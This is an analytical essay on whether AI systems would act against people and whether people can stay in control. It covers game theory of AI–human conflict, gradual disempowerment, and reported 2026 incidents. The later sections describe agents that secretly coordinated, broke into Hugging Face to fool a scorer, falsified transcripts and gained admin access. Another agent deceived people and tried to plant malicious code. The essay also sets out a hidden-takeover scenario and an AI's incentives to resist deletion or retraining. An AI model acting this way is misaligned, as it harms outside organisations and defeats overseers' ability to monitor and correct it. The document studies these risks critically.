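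The dispute over selection calls for different evidence. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the line between breeding and uncontrolled evolution will be of little use to regulators until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. Two obvious measures are the number of running copies that no person chose to start, and whether those copies pass on changes that no person approved. Researchers could also follow a trait such as deceptiveness through successive models. If it kept increasing despite developers' efforts to remove it, and people or machines copied the more deceptive systems most, Hendrycks would have the stronger case. If it kept declining, including in tests that the models couldn't recognize, the comparison with dog breeding would look sound.

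## Redundant or threatening: reasons to act against people

A machine with no wish to rule could still have a practical reason to act against people. Those who fear machine rule commonly give two such reasons, often together: machines will find people redundant, or find them threatening. These are separate judgements. People are redundant to a machine if it no longer needs them for anything, and threatening if they can interfere with what it does.

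Redundancy harms people by removing a reason to look after them. When a mine closes, the railway company stops running trains to the town beside it and the bank shuts its branch. Nobody at either company dislikes the residents, but serving them no longer pays. A threat gives a reason to do harm deliberately. An army may blow up a bridge because the enemy could cross it, even if its officers like the villagers who use it. A machine could likewise act against people because they might switch it off before it finished its task.

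People are unlikely to stay both useless and dangerous for long, because the work they do for machines also gives them power over machines. The engineers who run a power station are useful to a machine that needs electricity, and they can also cut it off. If machines take over the station, the engineers become less useful and less dangerous at once. A machine's reasons for acting therefore depend on both judgements:

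| | People can still interfere | People can no longer interfere |
|---|---|---|
| The machine needs people | It has reason to bargain with them or control them | It has reason to keep them alive and working |
| The machine doesn't need people | It has reason to disarm or destroy them | It has no reason to attack them, and none to avoid harming them |

Machines are most likely to attack when people are no longer useful but can still cause trouble. This period could last for some time, since people may still have armies after they have lost their jobs to machines.

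### Trading with a machine that is better at everything

Being worse than a machine at every task doesn't make people redundant. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, explain why with the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, faster than any accountant, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she does better to pay an accountant $300. The accountant has what economists call a comparative advantage, because he gives up less than she does by spending time on the return.

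The same reasoning can apply to a machine. Suppose that in one hour a machine and a person can each do one of two jobs:

| Work done in one hour | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Research problems solved | 1,000 | 1 |
| Computer racks repaired | 10 | 2 |

The machine is a thousand times better at research and five times better at repairs. But in the time it takes to repair a rack, the machine could solve 100 problems, while the person could solve only half a problem in the time she takes. Suppose the machine gives her 20 solutions for each rack she repairs. In an hour she repairs two racks and receives 40 solutions, instead of the one she could have found herself. The machine gives up 40 solutions, instead of the 200 it would have lost by doing the repairs. Any exchange rate between half a solution and 100 solutions per rack leaves both of them better off.

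If the machine became ten times better at research but no better at repairs, it would give up 1,000 solved problems for each repair it did itself, so it would gain even more by hiring her. Salib and Goldstein, drawing on the economist Noah Smith, therefore think people could trade profitably with machines long after machines had surpassed them at everything.

### When work doesn't pay for food

Comparative advantage guarantees that people can gain something from trade, but not that they can live on it. In the example, an hour of the person's work saves the machine 12 minutes. Nobody would pay more for her hour than those 12 minutes are worth, so

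highest wage = machine time saved × price of machine time

If machine time costs $100 an hour, she can earn up to $20 an hour. If new chip factories bring the price down to $5, she can earn at most $1. She still has a comparative advantage in repairs and could get the job at a low enough wage. But if she needs to earn $8 an hour to pay for food and rent, she can't afford to take it.

Working horses were in this position in the early twentieth century. The economic historian Gregory Clark writes in *A Farewell to Alms* that the number at work in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after steam engines arrived, and had fallen below two million by 1924. He observes that all the horses could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but that wage was too low to pay for their feed. Their owners bred fewer and sent many of the old ones to slaughter.

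People could also become too expensive to keep if their cost of living rises. Salib and Goldstein argue that this depends largely on which resource limits the machines. If the machines are short of computer chips, they can pay people in food and energy, because people don't need chips to live. If they are short of energy, people compete with them for it. Suppose the energy needed to feed and house the repair worker for each hour she works could run the machine for 30 minutes. Her work saves it 12 minutes, so employing her would leave it 18 minutes worse off. Salib and Goldstein accept that such a machine would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

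They expect very capable machines to relieve some shortages, for example by building fusion reactors. That would help only if the next shortage were of something people can do without, and a shortage of land would be as bad as one of energy. They also mention that wages could stay up because, as machines make most goods cheap, a larger share of spending may go to whatever still requires slow human work. This protects workers only if such work remains, perhaps because customers prefer a human nurse or musician.

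The comparison with horses is incomplete because people, unlike horses, can own property and vote. A person whose labour is worth $1 an hour can still live well on income from rent, shares or government payments. Falling wages would therefore lead to mass poverty only if people also lacked property or the political power to claim a share of what machines produce.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people might lose that political power because they had become redundant. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on people's work and so have to meet people's basic needs. Even murderous regimes needed human workers and soldiers, and eventually collapsed if they could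 not support them.

Machines could remove this dependence without seeking power or coordinating with one another. A firm that waits for a manager's approval loses business to one that lets AI decide at once. As people come to expect machines to take a job, fewer of them train for it, which makes people less useful even sooner. A government that gets its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. If citizens try to protect themselves through politics, the firms that profit from replacing them can spend some of that profit on lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

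They describe a milder and a harsher outcome. In the milder one, people stay rich but lose their say over what the economy does. If human incomes doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, people's share of all income would fall from nearly everything to about 2%. In the harsher one, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can't afford necessities even though the economy looks prosperous. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the harsher outcome as a flowchart. It concludes that managing this risk would largely mean controlling how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

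Theodore Kaczynski feared that people would hand over decisions to machines until they could not take them back. Kulveit's group explain why institutions might stop trying to return those decisions to people.

Oil-producing countries offer a rough test of the claim about taxes. Several Gulf monarchies get most of their revenue from oil and gas, and give their citizens little say in government, but they also pay for generous public services. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may still serve them, especially if it already had strong institutions.

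Pensioners are another encouraging case, since most of them no longer work, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. However, a government that ignored pensioners would still depend on their children, who work as police officers, soldiers and clerks. If machines did all those jobs, the government would no longer depend on them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such accounts society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He says that Kulveit's group include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, he says that a new technology opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it.

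Jedlička also argues that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Customers who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before anyone builds it. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as a forecast. Kulveit's group considers whether people would notice and resist, but mostly describes how resistance could fail. Jedlička's argument is weaker as a reason to expect a good outcome, because upheaval can also bring worse governments to power. Resistance also requires leverage. A general strike can stop a country only while the country needs its workers, so people would have to resist before they became redundant.

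### When striking first pays

In his 2017 essay "The Merge", Sam Altman informally described how people and machines could threaten each other, as two species that both want to be dominant. AI Impacts wrongly dates the remark to 2015. Altman hoped that people would avoid the conflict by merging with AI, perhaps through electrodes in the brain or just by becoming close friends with a chatbot. The alternative he saw, as Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* recounts, was for people to serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer.

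Conflict in Altman's sense doesn't have to end in an attack. Two politicians can both want to be president and settle it with an election. Whether a conflict leads to an attack depends on whether each side expects to do better by attacking or by holding back.

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, model this as a game. They start from the law's treatment of an AI system as its owner's property. If a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, the owner will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The system has a reason to resist, since it can't pursue its goals once the owner deletes or retrains it. The owner benefits from shutting it down, but everybody shares the danger if it fights back.

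Each side can attack or ignore the other. To attack means to try to disable the other side permanently, and for people it includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. Salib and Goldstein assign these payoffs:

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI ignores people | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

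If people attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for people. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains a great deal, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that a war between two attackers destroys the most. They acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game.

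For example, suppose that a surprise attack does so much damage that it is worth only 2,500 to the attacker. The AI would then prefer peace, as long as it trusted people to keep it. Let *q* be the chance that people attack. Attacking pays the AI more on average when

1,000*q* + 2,500(1 − *q*) > 3,000(1 − *q*)

which is true when *q* is greater than one third. Two sides that both prefer peace could therefore go to war because each thought the other fairly likely to attack.

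Changes in power make the problem worse. If people expect machines to be much stronger in five years, they have a reason to attack now, and the machines can infer this. Salib and Goldstein compare this with the Peloponnesian War, which Thucydides blamed on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power.

The game applies only to moderately powerful machines. People can switch off a weak machine without much risk, and they pose little threat to an overwhelmingly strong one, so it has no need to strike first. People who have lost their power are less of a threat for the same reason, but their safety would depend on the machine having no other use for what they own.

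### Contracts as a means to peace

Threatening to punish a machine would do little to prevent an attack if the machine already expects people to delete it. A law against deleting AI systems might help. In one version of the game that Salib and Goldstein consider, people under such a law exploit the AI without destroying it, and the AI obeys. The AI then gets a payoff of 1,500, compared with 1,000 from a war, and people get 3,500, compared with 3,000 from leaving the AI alone.

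But this peace is fragile. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the AI from rebelling. That would leave them with at most 2,999, so they would do better to leave the AI alone. But if they did, the AI would do better to attack.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. A contract not to start a war would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine design. In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a successful attack.

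Peace is still not certain, because attacking remains each side's best choice if each expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights early, while machines are weak, so that people can show good faith before anyone is able to attack.

The calculation also gives future trades the same value as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if the discount is steep enough, no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, a machine that valued next year's gains about 20% less than this year's would do better to attack. More frequent or more valuable trades would change that, so the result depends on how large the gains from trade are.

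A harder problem is that the example lets wealth from trade keep growing but gives the winner of a war a fixed prize. A victorious machine could keep building factories and computers, so a machine deciding whether to fight should compare its growth with and without people's help. The difference might be small if it could do their work nearly as cheaply itself. The contracts therefore prevent war only while people are not redundant, which is why Salib and Goldstein rely so heavily on comparative advantage.

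Fear of a war's damage could prevent an attack even if trade had no value. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side would get 40% on average, so both would do better to divide everything peacefully. But if the machines had a 95% chance of winning, they would average 76% and people only 4%. People would then have reason to accept a settlement that spared their lives but left them only 5% of the resources.

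Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, so that attacking people would stay dangerous for a machine. But the system would also give a machine a strong reason to disable it in secret before attacking.

Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. None of these groups could copy its own members to do the other group's work, so the findings may not apply to machines.

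The most obvious objection to the proposal is that machines with property could buy weapons, computers and political influence until they no longer needed peace. Salib and Goldstein respond that the rights should come with duties. Machines could lose their property if they bought weapons or improved their own abilities without human oversight, and they would have no right to copy themselves freely or to keep secrets from regulators. That might work for a time, but people would have to enforce the rules against machines that were growing richer and more capable. Companies, which Salib and Goldstein use as their model, often influence the laws that regulate them.

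Giving AI systems contract and property rights might avoid a war with them, but it could also hasten gradual disempowerment. Kulveit's group worry about AI systems that control a growing share of the economy, and these rights would let them do so legally. People might still end up with little say over their future.

### Indifference and slight concern

An indifferent machine gives no weight to what happens to people. It would leave a city alone if it could get metal more easily elsewhere, but it would dig the city up for metal if that saved a day. Grace illustrates how goals that seem compatible can still clash. If one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, red cubes would satisfy both, but the two would come into conflict if there weren't enough energy for both projects.

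Slight concern for people could make a large difference, depending on what share of its resources a machine would need to act on it. Suppose a machine would give up at most 1% of its resources to keep everyone alive and well, but doing so would take 10%. It would then leave people unprotected. If it later controlled a thousand times as much, protecting them would take only 0.01%, which it would easily give up. So slight concern protects people best once a machine has vast resources. Before then, they would need some other protection, such as still being useful.

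A machine that cared slightly about people might settle for an option that took fewer resources, such as preserving a small human population, much as people have done with mountain gorillas.

What the machine cares about also matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that leaving out a single human value could ruin the future. For instance, a machine that didn't understand boredom might repeat the same perfect moment forever. Grace doubts that machines trained on human examples would make this mistake, since programs that learn to generate faces don't leave out the nose. She suggests that a machine's values might be no further from one person's than other people's are.

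The comparison with faces is reassuring about ordinary situations, where there are plenty of examples to learn from, but less so about a machine with the power to remake the world, because nobody has ever been in that situation. Grace also points out that incentives usually keep even very bad people from doing much harm, but probably work less well on more capable agents.

If a machine cared slightly about people but also saw them as a threat, it would have reason to disarm them without killing them. It might take control of their weapons, power stations and computer factories, but otherwise leave them to live as they liked. People would survive, perhaps comfortably, but the machine would dominate them.

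## Whether people can stay in charge of more intelligent machines

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2026 that he doesn't expect people to keep control of machines by outwitting them (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). At the same conference a year earlier, he called a baby and its mother "the only model we have" of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He proposes giving AI "maternal instincts" so that it would want to protect people.

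### A baby and its mother

Hinton expects any intelligent agent to quickly develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. From this argument, known as instrumental convergence, he concludes that a superintelligence won't submit to people as an assistant does. People might still influence it, as a baby can get its mother out of bed by crying even though she doesn't submit to the baby.

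A machine able to rewrite its own code might delete its instinct to care for people. Hinton answered this worry in a talk in Tenerife in October 2026, reported in ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). He said a mother may long to sleep while her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that keeps her awake, because she knows the baby would suffer. The answer is sound but incomplete. Agents have a reason to keep their present goals, so a machine that truly cared about people would try to go on caring, but a machine whose training had given it slightly wrong goals would try to keep those too.

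A baby can make its mother come, but she is still in charge of it, however loving she is. Hinton is open about this. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, he wrote on a slide at a Toronto conference that he hoped AI would want humans "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". Even in his best outcome, machines would be in charge of people, as the gorilla argument predicts, though they would be kind.

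The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a longtime friend of Hinton's, told CNN that his proposal was "the wrong way to frame it", ABC17 News reported. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Most people would probably prefer that too, but it leaves open how they would keep their agency beside machines that could outthink them.

It is also unclear whether a machine could have a maternal instinct. Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who objects that maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. She adds that a machine can at best simulate caring, with no guarantee that it will continue once incentives change. Thagard's objection isn't decisive, since a machine wouldn't need a mother's hormones if it reliably acted like a mother. Boran's concern about incentives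 is more serious, and it applies to human parents too. In nineteenth-century Milan, parents left thousands of babies a year at the foundling home, and many of these parents were married couples too poor to raise another child. Boran also calls the metaphor sexist because it treats self-sacrifice as natural to women, though Hinton could make the same proposal about parents in general.

An instinct can also respond to the wrong thing. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed her eggs out of the nest and grown to several times her size, because its gaping beak and loud call trigger her to feed it. A machine that had learned to respond to signs of human wellbeing might likewise produce those signs without improving anyone's wellbeing.

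Hinton calls his idea "the best I can do here, so far". *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, published in November 2026, describes an attempt to build it into neural networks. In this design, the network first learns to care about people, and its own reward can't alter that disposition afterwards. This would stop a machine from gradually trading people's welfare for its own success. But the makers would still have to do the hard part, getting the disposition right, before they fixed it in place.

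*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) proposes that people act as parents to AI. They would control it closely at first, then give it more influence as it showed that it was becoming cooperative, much as parents do with teenagers. The plan depends on people being able to tell real cooperation from faked cooperation. Hinton warns of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that rigged its emissions tests, in which a system behaves well when it notices it is being tested.

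### Voters, employers and prison guards

Hinton's claim that there is only one model is too strong. People often control others who are cleverer or know more than they do, and this control does not depend on maternal instincts.

Voters who know little economics can vote out a government that employs hundreds of economists. Ministers who lose an election leave office because the courts, the police and their own colleagues expect them to, and because millions of people would be hard to govern by force. Shared interests also help voters stay in control, since economists use the same hospitals and pay the same taxes as everyone else. And experts disagree in public, so a voter who doubts one can listen to another.

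Outnumbering the machines would give people little protection if a company could copy them by the million. Law would also be weaker. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out that licensing, liability and sanctions all depend on the state's ability to compel obedience. The advantage people would most likely keep is a second opinion, because they could ask one AI system to check another, provided the two didn't cooperate against them.

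The owner of an airline usually can't fly a plane, yet the pilots mostly do what the owner wants because they need their wages, the law enforces their contracts, and the owner can hire other pilots. Some of this would also apply to machines, and a machine would be easier to replace than a pilot. But a machine doesn't need a wage to live, and an owner who can't judge its work may not know when to replace it.

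Owners can also come to depend on their staff too much. The sultans of thirteenth-century Egypt bought boys from abroad and trained them as elite soldiers, the Mamluks. In 1250 a group of these soldiers killed the new sultan, and Mamluks then ruled Egypt for more than 250 years. They weren't more intelligent than the sultans, who had chosen, trained and armed them. The dynasty lost control because it relied on them for its defence and had nobody strong enough to stop them.

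Confinement can work even when the prisoner is more intelligent than the guards. Some prisoners are much cleverer than their guards and understand exactly how the prison works, but the walls, the number of guards and the police beyond the gate keep them inside. Developers apply the same idea when they run an AI system in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The weakness of this method is that a prisoner needs only one gap that the guards have missed. Hinton makes the same point about cyberattacks, where the defender has to stop every attempt.

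In all these cases both sides have human brains, so the gap between them is far smaller than the gap between a gorilla and a person. A parasite can influence an animal across a much wider gap. *Toxoplasma gondii* is a single cell with no brain, but infected rats and mice lose much of their fear of cats, the only animals in which the parasite can breed sexually. It changes the rat from the inside rather than outthinking it, which is closer to what people can do with a machine than any election or prison is.

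### Makers and the off switch

People choose what an AI system learns from, which behaviour its training rewards, what it can connect to and whether anyone gets to use it, whereas apes had no control over how humans evolved. Joseph Carlsmith gave this difference the most weight, and it is the strongest reason to think that people won't end up like gorillas.

Developers can also study a machine in ways that nobody can study a person, which helps them judge how it will behave. They can put a hundred copies in the same situation, change one detail and try again. Many current models reason in text before they act, and developers can read that text.

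How much the advantage helps depends on whether people use it and understand the machines they have made. Hinton fears that AI systems will move to more efficient internal languages that people can't follow. He told the audience in Tenerife that he didn't think much time was left to intervene while people still understood the systems.

Nick Bostrom objects that an intelligent adversary anticipates the off switch. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarizes a stronger claim from his book, that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. *From Slaves to Synths?* adds that such a machine might manipulate people into compliance, and says the "kill switch" is comforting only while machines remain fallible.

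Bostrom is surely right that such a machine would foresee an off switch, but it could foresee the switch and still be unable to stop people from using it. To make the switch useless, the machine would need somewhere else to run, or people who would refuse to press it. They might refuse because the machine had persuaded them, or because hospitals and power grids depended on it. Either would take time to arrange, and people might notice.

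The two arguments therefore apply at different times. The makers' advantage is greatest while machines are weak, but Bostrom describes a machine that is already superintelligent and unfriendly. Staying in charge depends largely on whether people can learn from the weaker machines how the stronger ones will behave, and whether they act on what they learn. The incidents of 2026 offer some evidence about both.

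### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had reduced the safeguards for these tests and intended the AI agents to work alone, without internet access. Agents that were stuck on their tasks found a way to leave messages for one another and to get online. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

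Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

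At first it looked as if the agents wanted to steal the answers and didn't know this was wrong. Fortune (2026) suggested in late July that they may not have thought of it as cheating. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence", told CNN that the models were "amoral", not evil, and didn't know they were cheating.

Wijk and colleagues found, however, that the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers. The agents believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got those answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. No such check existed, so the attack did not improve their scores. The agents generally recognized that the attack was outside their task, but joined it anyway.

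The investigators had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 of the agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
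| Resetting the software they had to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators classified the main motive of about 60 of the agents as understanding or reaching the scorer, and that of about 30 as finding solutions or other agents' records. They had no time to check these classifications carefully.

An agent exceeds its task's limits when it does something its users didn't allow in order to finish the task. It seeks power when it collects means that would serve many purposes, or tries to stop people from controlling it. Most of the reasons in the table are of the first kind. The 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials come closer to seeking power, and some agents reasoned that general capabilities would be useful to the group, whatever each member's task was. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, since the agents' narrow goal of getting a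 passing score on a test led them to gather access that could have served almost any goal.

They targeted Hugging Face because it owned something they thought they could use. Nothing in the report suggests that they had anything against the company or wanted to rule anyone. The incident therefore supports the claim that machines can have a reason to act against people without ill will, though the harm fell far short of domination.

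The agents also showed little sign of a survival instinct. Several agreed to experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results would help the others. One that still had a very large budget left hesitated, then concluded "Sacrifice rational." Many of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they gave up less than it might seem. Another abandoned its experiment minutes before finishing because the experiment put its task at risk. The agents seem to have valued continuing to run mainly for what they could still achieve.

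The agents' willingness to help one another is more worrying. Nobody had told them to cooperate, and most had different tasks, yet the investigators saw no free-riding. OpenAI thinks the habit carried over from training that taught models to work in teams. When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined in. Some others refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical", and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

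### How people lost control and got it back

People stopped the agents, but slowly. OpenAI traced the first message between agents to 12 May. One of its teams noticed such activity in late May, but its significance didn't reach the people who later handled the security response. In early July, engineers rebuilt the software the agents were using and unintentionally wiped their messages. Within days the agents had a new message board. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, and they turned back to OpenAI's systems, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

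The agents put up little resistance to people. When Hugging Face cut off access, one agent seems to have concluded that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. A machine trying to evade its makers would presumably have reacted differently. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, which matters because people use such records to see what a machine has done. However, the falsified entries that the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer.

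OpenAI's explanation of the causes supports the view that makers have an advantage. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training had also reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating in the model mainly responsible. The makers had therefore shaped this behaviour unintentionally. They can reward models for reporting that a task is impossible, and OpenAI says it is now doing so.

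The company also reran the test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, and found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim deserves some caution, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with this incident in mind.

Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when there are very many agents. If each one independently has a chance *p* of starting a break-in, the chance that at least one of *n* agents does so is

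1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If safeguards cut *p* from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents tries is still about 86%. In July, one agent's request for help was enough to start the main message board, so safeguards also have to stop the first agent from drawing in the rest.

### Halfway to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

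She imagines that after another jump of the same size, agents could maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company, and she expects them to be capable of this within about six months. The hidden agents could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents could gain control of the company and the AI it built. Governments and armies might depend on that AI by then.

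Cotra's scenario is a good reply to anyone who thinks an off switch is enough to keep people in charge, since it explains how machines might get past it without a fight. But "more than 50%" is an impression, and nobody has a way to measure it. The scenario also assumes that agents will want to hide from people. She acknowledges that these agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, although she thinks they easily could have been if they had focused on fooling people.

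One reader replied that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description, because hiding information can be a useful way to complete a task. That is true but not very reassuring, because the same persistence would give an agent a reason to deceive its supervisors if its success depended on their not noticing something. The investigation did not cover whether these agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

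### The British test runs

Britain's AI Security Institute reported a smaller set of incidents in August 2026. It had given AI agents one cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs (8%), an agent took unauthorized actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Of the 19 such actions, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with some of its safeguards switched off, took two.

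In the most serious case, Mythos 5 used fake identities to deceive people and tried to plant malicious code. Scientific American reports that the person who maintained the targeted software rejected the code, and that the institute found no evidence of harm to anyone. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

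In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the conduct the institute found "genie behavior". A genie in a story grants a wish in a way its owner never wanted. Similarly, an agent that behaves this way exceeds the limits of its task without seeking power. Some agents did leave behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse, which is a small step towards gathering resources, but this had little practical effect.

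These runs support the claim that a machine can come to treat people as means or obstacles without being told to. They are weak evidence that people can't prevent the consequences, since one careful maintainer stopped the worst attempt by rejecting the code. Relying on that would be unwise, because another maintainer might have accepted it.

The British and OpenAI incidents both happened during hacking tests, where the task is to get past defences. An agent that breaks rules there may behave quite differently in an everyday task such as planning a holiday. But the problem has appeared at several companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July that their models had broken out of test environments and hacked other systems, and Egan reports that Meta disclosed a similar case in early August.

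### Machines watching machines

Wijk and colleagues had so much material to read about what AI systems had done in the break-in that they needed AI agents to do most of the analysis. They describe these agents as often unreliable. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had played a smaller part in the break-in.

Speed is likely to increase this dependence. In July, the agents sent an average of about ten messages or files a minute. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At the July rate, agents would send about 300 messages or files in that time. The company eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without human involvement. Hinton also expects people to need help from machines, and says only caring AIs will protect people from rogue ones.

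This is the voter's method of asking a second expert, which works only if that expert is independent. In July, most of the agents that met others breaking the rules joined them, but those agents were working on the same test and could gain from the cheating. A monitor with different training and nothing to gain might report it. Developers can test for that by showing the monitor thousands of recorded break-ins before they rely on it.
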